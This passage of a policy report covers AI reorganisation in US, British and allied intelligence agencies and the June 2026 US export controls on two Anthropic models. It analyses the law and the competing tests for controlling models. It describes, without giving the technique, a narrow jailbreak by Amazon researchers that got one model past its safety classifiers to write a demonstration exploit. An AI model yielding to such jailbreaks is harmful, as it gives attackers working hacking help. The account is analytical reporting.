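The NSA had an AI office before Rudd's plan. Nakasone announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* reported that the center brought together scattered work on threats to AI systems and was meant to help the Pentagon's suppliers and the operators of national security systems use AI safely. In April 2024, the center published guidance with allied agencies on running AI systems securely.

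That is a defensive job, while the AI mission centre could have a much wider one, such as supplying models to analysts and hackers across the agency. The NSA has not published the new centre's duties. The agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take analysts days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the new centre absorbs the old one, the people who look for weaknesses in AI systems may report to a chief whose main task is to get those systems into use.

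Cyber Command appointed its first chief AI officer in 2025. The second, Ronzelle Green, came from a research role at the agency that analyses satellite images (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The command asked for $5 million for a project called "AI for Cyber Operations" in the 2026 financial year and $138 million in 2027, though Congress may grant less.

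Green inherits uncoordinated pilot projects spread throughout the command. An unnamed official told Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing", and others hoped Green would bring the projects together. The extra money could make that harder, because a team with its own budget has less reason to join someone else's project.

### The CIA

The CIA gathers intelligence mainly through human sources, but it also has hackers. In October 2025 its director, John Ratcliffe, made the Center for Cyber Intelligence a full mission centre, which means that its head reports directly to him and the centre gets priority for staff and money. A CIA spokeswoman confirmed the change, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*. A former CIA official predicted a clash if Cyber Command also becomes more aggressive, because the Pentagon would expect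 to run operations meant to deter other countries.

The centre had belonged to the Directorate of Digital Innovation since 2015. Ratcliffe turned what remained of that directorate into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which runs the agency's own cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and has no offensive role. He announced the change at a technology conference in June 2026, according to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*, and said the CIA was also standardising its data so that officers could search all of it. AI models also need access to that data to connect information from different reports.

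Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, has said the CIA will give analysts AI "coworkers" inside their existing software, according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). These tools will help draft key judgements, edit reports and compare them with the agency's standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and recently used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time.

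Ellis has also made the clearest claim that a reorganisation worked. In September 2026 he said the cyber centre had provided the intelligence that let American forces seize the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro within four minutes of landing, and he presented this as a benefit of the centre's new status. He gave no details of the methods or sources, according to CyberScoop's *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*.

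The operation took place in early January, less than three months after the promotion, so the centre's hackers must have acquired most of their skills, and perhaps their access to Venezuelan networks, under the old structure. Ellis may be right that the new structure helped, but one success is not enough to distinguish its effect from that of a large budget and years of preparation. The CIA's official biography of Ratcliffe credits him with a 25% increase in foreign intelligence collection, but does not explain what the agency counted or how much of the intelligence was useful.

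Reorganisation is evidence of what leaders consider important and of who has gained money and authority, but not of better results. An agency can always cite one good operation, so testing whether a reorganisation worked would require choosing a measure beforehand, such as the time from intercepting a message to warning the unit it concerns, and comparing the figures before and after. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for that comparison in secret.

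### Britain

Britain has changed its intelligence agencies less dramatically, and few of the changes concern AI alone. In December 2026, GCHQ created the post of Tech Fellow for a senior expert who works on the hardest technical problems across the organisation and helps shape its technology strategy. The first holder is Paul Chichester, according to Martin (2026), in *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*. GCHQ announced the appointment itself, so it is more certain than most of the NSA's changes.

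Chichester's career shows how closely British attackers and defenders work together. He spent 25 years in offensive and defensive cyber roles before helping to found the NCSC a decade ago, and he ran its operations until this move. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, valued his experience of both sides. An American expert would have to move between CISA and the NSA to have the same career.

Britain set up the NCSC in the same year that Rogers launched NSA21, also to let defenders benefit from what spies know. It kept the defenders inside GCHQ but gave them a separate name, a public role and a chief executive who talks to companies, so companies know whom to call. The NCSC has lasted ten years with that structure, though that doesn't prove the structure works better than NSA21's.

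The National Cyber Force got its third commander in September 2026, according to *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources because the government had not yet named the commander. The first commander came from GCHQ and the second from the armed forces. Alternating between the two may help keep their partnership balanced. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to defend military networks and coordinate the armed forces' part in offensive cyber work, which gives the National Cyber Force another organisation to work with.

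The most visible change is to the body that tests AI models, which Britain founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. It had already been testing models' cyber abilities before the renaming, so its priorities changed more than its methods. It still publishes many of its results, which an intelligence agency would rarely do.

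The centre of government has also changed. In August 2026 Ollie Ilott became head of an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). A taskforce close to the prime minister can settle disputes between ministries, but it may draw the best people away from them.

### Other countries

The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI in June 2026, but they do not all organise their agencies the same way. Australia puts most of this work in one agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects signals intelligence, carries out cyber attacks and runs the country's civilian cyber defence. In 2022 the government promised it A$9.9 billion over ten years to add about 1,900 staff and triple its offensive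 cyber capability, with AI among the planned investments. The programme began before ChatGPT was released, so this growth cannot be a response to frontier models.

Four democracies outside the American and British systems have made different choices about who attacks and who defends.

| Country | Main bodies that break into foreign networks | Main civilian defender | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
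| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Same agency |
| France | Foreign intelligence service (DGSE) and military cyber command | ANSSI, under the prime minister | Separate |
| Germany | Foreign intelligence service (BND) and armed forces | BSI, under the interior ministry | Separate |
| Israel | Unit 8200 of military intelligence, among others | National Cyber Directorate, under the prime minister | Separate |

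France has the clearest example of a central AI unit. In 2024 its armed forces ministry founded an agency for defence AI, AMIAD, to build systems for all the services, with its own computing power for secret data. But the government still depends on a foreign supplier for some purposes, as its domestic intelligence service has bought data-analysis software from the American company Palantir since 2016.

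Germany's defensive agency, the BSI, grew out of an office of the foreign intelligence service and became independent in 1991. A company that reports a flaw to it can be more confident that German spies will not use the flaw, though the BSI is overseen by the interior ministry, which is also responsible for the federal police.

Israel offers more evidence about AI itself, most of it from journalists and anonymous soldiers. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had built a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Existing models handled formal Arabic well but spoken dialects poorly. The unit also depended on outside suppliers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud and AI services, after reports that it was using them to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians'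 phone calls.

In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015, and put a separate Cyberspace Force directly under the country's top military body. Like the NSA, it undid a merger after less than ten years. China's civilian intelligence agencies also buy hacking from private firms, as leaked documents from the contractor i-Soon showed in 2024. Much less is reliably known about where AI fits into these organisations, and the operations described earlier are better evidence of Chinese hackers' tools than of their chain of command.

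### A central AI unit or AI staff in every team

A central unit suits an agency with few AI experts. It can negotiate with suppliers once, check a model's security once and give everyone the same version. The unit fails when it builds things nobody needs. Engineers who have never worked on a counter-terrorism desk may spend a year on a summarising tool when analysts really need help finding the right recording. The warning sign is that many people try a tool in its first month but few still use it in its sixth. Teams may also start buying their own software because the central unit has a long waiting list.

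AI staff who sit with the analysts or operators learn what the work requires and can fix a tool the same day. The danger, as the official at Cyber Command described, is that many teams each build their own version. Two of them may pay for the same product, and nobody may know which models have processed which secrets. An agency can test for this by asking its staff for a complete list of the AI systems in use, and it has lost control of those systems if the list takes three weeks to produce.

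The CIA's plan combines the two approaches. Its new directorate supplies the common technology, and the AI "coworkers" are built into analysts' own tools. The NSA's AI centre could work the same way, or it could become another office whose approval everyone needs.

### Offence and defence together or apart

AI strengthens the case for keeping attackers and defenders together, because both can use the same model to find flaws. Hackers who get past a security product can show defenders how to improve it, and defenders who catch a foreign intruder can pass the intruder's method on to the hackers. Scarce experts can also move between the two kinds of work, as Chichester did.

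The merger fails when one side's interests prevail. Spies can usually name the intelligence they would lose if the agency disclosed a flaw, but nobody sees the attacks that a repair prevents. The Cipher Brief's *National Security Agency plans major reorganization* recorded concerns about NSA21's merger at the time. Software companies may hesitate to share details of their weaknesses with people who work beside hackers. Signs that a merger is failing would include companies reporting fewer incidents to the agency, or the agency disclosing a smaller share of flaws as AI finds more of them.

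Separate agencies earn that trust more easily, but the defenders may learn about threats too late. In April the NSA had Mythos Preview while CISA did not. It would be an especially bad sign if a defensive agency first heard of a flaw from a hacked hospital when the intelligence agency had known about it for months. Investigators could check for this after each major incident by comparing when each agency learned of the flaw.

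### Building models or buying them

No intelligence agency is known to have built a general model as capable as those of the leading companies, so agencies buy models for most work. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced a new purchasing system to work faster with American companies. According to Ellis, new technology used to take an average of two to three years to reach CIA officers. The agency now aims for six months and has completed more than 400 purchases within that time.

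Slow purchasing is a problem when models improve quickly. If the length of cyber tasks the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 34-fold during a two-year purchase but only about 2.4-fold during a six-month one. However, the 400 quick purchases are not evidence that officers use what the agency bought.

Buying AI fails when a supplier withdraws, changes its terms or cannot meet a special need. Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200 is one example. Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and wanted several suppliers. NSPM-11 later applied that policy across the national security agencies. An agency can test whether having several suppliers makes it independent by switching off its main one for a day and checking whether work continues.

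An agency has reason to build its own model when it has data that no company has, as Unit 8200 did with spoken Arabic. Training an open-weight model further on secret data is cheaper. The usual failure is that the agency's model falls behind commercial ones, but its builders have invested too much to stop working on it. The agency can detect this by regularly giving its model and the best commercial one the same tasks, and having judges compare the results without knowing which model produced them. Another warning sign is analysts repeatedly copying unclassified material into a commercial model.

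### Approval before action or review afterwards

The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, urged in December 2026 that humans stay involved in all key decisions about AI, according to the Associated Press's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). The CIA has promised something similar for its AI coworkers. Neither statement specifies which decisions are important enough to require human involvement, or whether a person must approve an action in advance or can check it later.

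Approval in advance is best for actions that are hard to undo, such as disabling a foreign power station or planting a tool that might spread, because a person can stop a mistake before it becomes a diplomatic crisis. But approval becomes a formality when there are too many requests. If an AI agent asks for permission 600 times a day and a careful answer takes five minutes, the agency needs 50 hours of review a day, or more than six people working eight-hour shifts. Two people would have about a minute and a half for each request.

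Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target for bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army disputed this and said its rules required analysts to verify each target independently. Both accounts could be accurate, because officers may not have had time to follow the rules.

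If reviewers approve 995 of 1,000 requests, they may be careless or their system may be very reliable. The agency can find out which by secretly adding, for example, 20 requests that the reviewers ought to refuse. If they approve 15 of those, the approval step gives very little protection.

Reviewing actions after they happen suits those that are frequent, reversible and urgent, such as cutting off an infected computer when an intruder needs only 29 minutes to reach others. It fails when nobody reads the logs, or when the harm happens before anyone reads them. Signs of failure include a growing backlog of unread cases and the same mistake appearing in two consecutive reviews.

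In Britain, GCHQ generally needs a warrant before it hacks a target's equipment. A minister issues the warrant, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it. In an urgent case the minister can act alone, but the commissioner must review the warrant within three working days and can cancel it. This system was designed for people who prepare one operation at a time. An AI agent that opens a new route into a network every few minutes could stay within a single warrant for weeks, so the warrant's wording would matter more than how many people signed it.

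## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

While intelligence agencies were reorganising to use frontier models, the US government began requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two of them. This made the two models unavailable to almost everyone, including some NSA analysts. In practice, the government was treating them as weapons, although no American law lists AI models as weapons.

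### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block any that look like hacking.

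A jailbreak gets past such safeguards, usually by phrasing a request in an unusual way. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, while a narrow one unlocks very few. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

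Researchers at Amazon then found a narrow one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic employees who fit that definition.

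Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a protest letter over the weekend. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority and evidence (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, office of Representative Sam Liccardo, 2026). A customer sued on 23 June.

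In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also made four commitments:

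- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

### How the law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations, which define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A technical drawing may therefore need a licence, just as a machine does.

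A transfer can count as an export without crossing a border. If a company in California gives a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, called a deemed export.

BIS usually announces new controls publicly, but it can also notify one company by private letter that certain transactions now need a licence. It has often used these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but no earlier one had been nearly as broad.

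Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about that risk, but it finds no precedent for using a risk involving a few countries' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

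A larger difficulty is that the regulations were written for discrete transfers. A company ships a machine or emails a file to a known recipient, who then has it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a request over the internet, Anthropic's computers run the model, and the user gets back an answer but never has the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might be trying to control:

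- **The weights.** These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. They fit the regulations best. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers it might need to fix the problem.
- **The answers.** An answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. However, Lutnick's letter did not refer to individual answers or say which controlled items they would help to produce, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.
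- **Use of the running model.** BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

The government could reply that remote use lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly work out the original source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly.

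Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with the letter's text available, calls the basis "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had.

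### Competing accounts of the cause

The Amazon jailbreak is the best-documented cause because both sides agree that it led to the directive, though they disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Amodei refused and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working "cyber weapon".

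Anthropic described it as a request to read some code and fix its flaws. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that one outside researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings agreed, saying Amazon's researchers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Neither Amazon nor the government has published the report, so the public can't check either description.

A more alarming account is that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributed this to one unnamed person, who did not identify the group or explain how it got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Lutnick's letter did mention a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy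 the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). But he had to state such a risk to use that legal power, so the letter is weak evidence that anyone had gained access.

The dispute about a foreign partner is better supported. In early June, Anthropic gave SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, access to Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, the White House soon asked Anthropic to end that access, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom has only seven employees in China, but its parent group has large businesses there. Two unnamed White House officials told The Washington Post that the administration had been considering controls for several weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators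 Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. South Korea's three big operators denied any connection to the controls.

SK Telecom's access may explain why officials reacted so strongly to Amazon's warning a few days later, but it can't fully explain the directive, since Anthropic had already ended that access. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* summarises WIRED's reporting as saying that the two incidents together made the White House lose confidence in Anthropic.

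Some observers also suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Sacks denied any link between the earlier dispute and the controls. The quick settlement also suggests that the administration had a goal other than punishing the company, though the dispute may have made officials less patient.

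Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified about the decision to a House committee in July. He would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had made this evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing institute. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were good but the remaining risk was too high, though outsiders cannot tell without its assessment.

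### Two tests, applied to the same facts

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two rules a government could use to decide which models to control. An incremental-risk test restricts a model only if it adds materially to what adversaries can do without it. A capability-based test restricts a model because it has a sensitive capability, regardless of what adversaries can do without it.

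Anthropic's defence depends on the incremental-risk test. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and the results allow a direct comparison of the two rules.

| Fact | Incremental-risk test | Capability-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 found several flaws for Amazon | No control: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 found the same ones | Control |
| Fable 5 wrote one demonstration exploit | No control: every other model tested could write it, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 | Control, and the other models qualify too |
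| Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, according to Anthropic | Control, if Anthropic is right | Control |

The two tests therefore give different results for the behaviour that Amazon found in Fable 5, but may give the same result for Mythos 5. In his first letter, Lutnick treated the models alike. A government that applied the incremental-risk test consistently could have left Fable 5 on sale and restricted only Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already limited to very few organisations.

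This conclusion depends on the safeguards continuing to work. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. Officials could apply the incremental-risk test to what a user might get if the safeguards failed completely. They could then treat Amazon's finding as a sign that the safeguards were unreliable, even though the output that got through revealed nothing new. The risk Fable 5 added would then depend on the chance of a complete failure, and nobody has published an estimate.

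The incremental-risk test is attractive mainly because it avoids restrictions that do harm without any benefit. If an attacker can get the same help from a free Chinese model, banning the American one mostly hurts American companies and their customers. The test also keeps controls rare, so officials can concentrate on the few models that offer attackers something new.

But it is hard to apply. Officials would need up-to-date knowledge of what every other model can do, including foreign ones, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity. The least careful developer in the world would also set the standard for everyone else. And the test can fail when progress comes in small steps. If each new model is 5% more capable than the best one already available, and officials consider 5% too little to matter, then after 20 releases the newest model is about 2.7 times as capable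 as the model available at the start (1.05²⁰), and no release has triggered a control.

Officials need much less information to apply a capability-based test, because they only have to examine one model. The test also lets them act early, whereas a government that waits for proof may be too late. As Hoefer puts it, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". The drawback is that the test covers too many models, since almost every frontier model has some ability that could alarm somebody. In this case it would have covered Haiku 4.5, which was already old and comparatively weak.

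The point about recall applies much more strongly to published weights than to models a developer hosts itself. Once weights are published, people can copy them within hours and nobody can take them back. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide on the evening it received the order, but it could not take back the answers they had already given, including any exploits and any data that rivals had collected for distillation. These accumulate the longer a model is available, so there is some reason to act quickly even against a service that its owner can switch off.

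Hoefer's main complaint is that the government has not chosen between the tests. CAISI already examines what models can do, but no published rule links particular results to particular restrictions. Anthropic, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, which is the same as the incremental-risk test. The others are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

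### Rival models and Chinese substitutes

According to the protest letter, users could get the disputed ability from GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Chinese models (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). This matches Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the Commerce Department has published no tests that contradict it.

The US government has some legal power over OpenAI's models but very little over Chinese ones. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the government decides. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

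That argument is convincing for the ability described in Amazon's report but weaker for Mythos 5. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept" for a flaw, while only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. The July ExploitBench results fit this, because Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model than the one Anthropic tested, still lagged far behind the strongest American models at writing exploits. A control can delay adversaries if they have no good substitute yet for the ability it restricts.

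The delay would probably last only months, given how closely open-weight models have followed closed ones. Those months are valuable if defenders use them to repair software. The June directive wasted some of that time because it also took the models away from defenders.

### Costs to customers, defenders and allies

Every Fable 5 customer lost access for 18 days. The disruption was probably limited, because the model had been public for only three days and few companies can have come to depend on it. A more lasting problem is that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

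Defenders had more to lose from the shutdown. Stamos told Axios that the administration had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Companies might respond by making their models refuse more security work, even clearly defensive requests. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired during the shutdown, so the harm to security is plausible but unmeasured.

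Allies lost access to a tool that some had only just received. Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, ten days before the directive. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reports that the South Korean members included Samsung, SK Hynix and the government's internet security agency. Allies also waited longer than American users to regain access. The organisations that Anthropic reconnected after 26 June were American, and on 30 June it was still discussing the return of its international partners with the US government.

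James Lewis, a technology specialist at CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls the ban "irrelevant". He argues that at least four other countries have hacking capabilities equal or close to America's, and that China says it has two or three programs that, like Mythos, find software flaws. The ban therefore denied China very little, but it showed foreign customers that Washington might cut them off without warning. Lewis expects European and Asian buyers to look for less erratic suppliers, which in practice would mean Chinese ones.

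Lewis is persuasive about the ban's breadth, but parts of his evidence are thin. He cites a Chinese announcement rather than test results, and he gives no figures for customers who switched. He also says that there are no real-world examples of AI's danger, unlike that of missiles and chemical weapons. Anthropic had already described the Chinese espionage campaign run through Claude, although that group used a much weaker model than Mythos 5.

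Some Europeans feared the export controls showed that Washington could switch off their AI at will. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) accepts that the controls may have been misguided or disproportionate, but says they were not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The fact that American users also lost access supports his view. European buyers may still worry, because losing a supplier is just as damaging when it is accidental.

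### The case for the government's action

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells it computing power, had warned the administration. The warning is more credible because Amazon had reasons not to damage the company. According to Sacks, officials asked for a fix before they imposed the control. Their testing scheme was ten days old, voluntary and unfinished, so they had no ordinary procedure for making a company withdraw a model. They made the control temporary, and it ended with better safeguards and closer cooperation.

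A cautious official could also argue that wrongly leaving the models available could do far more harm than wrongly shutting them down. Suppose there was a 1% chance that somebody would find a universal jailbreak while the government was checking the report. A shutdown would then be worthwhile if the expected harm from such a jailbreak was more than 100 times the harm from the shutdown. A serious attack on hospitals or power companies might well exceed that threshold.

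But the same calculation applies to almost any powerful model, since no developer can make its safeguards perfect. Anthropic warned that this standard would halt all new releases. The calculation also doesn't justify how the government acted. Officials could have given Anthropic a few days to separate American from foreign users, or exempted allied security agencies and Anthropic's staff from the start. Lutnick later exempted the staff.

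William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that every option has serious drawbacks. Controls that are too strict deprive American companies of revenue and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, while controls that are too loose let the technology reach China and Russia. Leaks matter more than they used to because China is now a capable rival that can make good use of the technology. Reinsch also doubts that any technical fix will last. His argument supports the government's concern about safeguards but not its choice of remedy.

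As a more moderate remedy, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list the technical abilities that concern it in a public category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know the threshold. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) finds that the government has neither a trusted process for judging such risks nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem.

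### One short case

The episode is strong evidence of how much power the government has in practice. The Commerce Department stopped the worldwide use of two commercial products within hours, without publicly explaining its grounds. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter, although State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications. The episode also showed that a rule about foreigners in effect applies to everyone if a company can't tell which of its users are foreign.

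It is unknown whether the control prevented any attack. There may have been none to prevent, and 18 days without a known disaster would be likely with or without the control. The case also does not show how well adversaries could evade a longer control, because Anthropic cut off all users and foreigners had nothing to gain by posing as Americans. A company that checked its users' identities might keep its American customers, but it would also have to deal with foreign users who had false papers or American accomplices.

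It is also too early to blame the directive for a general loss of trust in American suppliers. Customers who need months to switch suppliers could not have done it in 18 days, and those who left later may have wanted a cheaper model. A survey of foreign buyers, or figures for Anthropic's foreign sales before and after June, would be better evidence than the predictions made that summer.

The clearest effect so far is on the voluntary testing scheme. On 26 June another developer, apparently OpenAI, released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. In July a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still legally decline to take part, but it now has to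 consider that it might receive a letter like Anthropic's.

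## Earlier attempts to control knowledge and code as weapons

The June directive ended too soon for anyone to measure its long-term effects, but some earlier government controls on knowledge and software lasted for decades. Four earlier controls resemble those on frontier AI, each in a different way.

| What governments controlled | Rule | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Information about nuclear weapons | Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954 | Atomic Energy Commission, later the Department of Energy |
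| Encryption | Arms-export regulations, then civilian export regulations from the end of 1996 | State Department, then Commerce Department, with advice from the NSA |
| Tools for making and running spyware | Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, as amended in December 2013 | Each member government separately |
| Weights of the most advanced closed AI models | Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, January 2025 | Commerce Department |

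### Nuclear information

An ordinary government document becomes secret when an official classifies it, but information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, until the government releases it. A physicist who works out a bomb design without ever seeing a government paper is not allowed to publish it. Because this secrecy classification covers an entire subject and binds private citizens, it restricts people much as a weapon classification would.

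The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the American wartime project. Britain followed in 1952. British scientists had helped build the American bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing later work with its ally, so Britain spent years repeating that work.

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began testing how much protection secrecy gave. It asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts expected to work.

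The best-known court case began in March 1979, when the government obtained an injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the principle from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, a greater harm than the damage a mistaken ban would do to free speech.

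It then turned out that reports containing similar information had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November. Four other countries had tested hydrogen bombs by then, and nobody has shown that the article helped another country build one.

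Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Secrecy probably slowed some of the others, and deterrence and treaties also played a part, but the most reliable barrier was the difficulty of obtaining the nuclear material. A simple bomb needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium or several kilograms of plutonium, and the plants that produce them are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs that material, while someone who copies an AI model's weights needs only computers to run it.

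### Encryption as a munition

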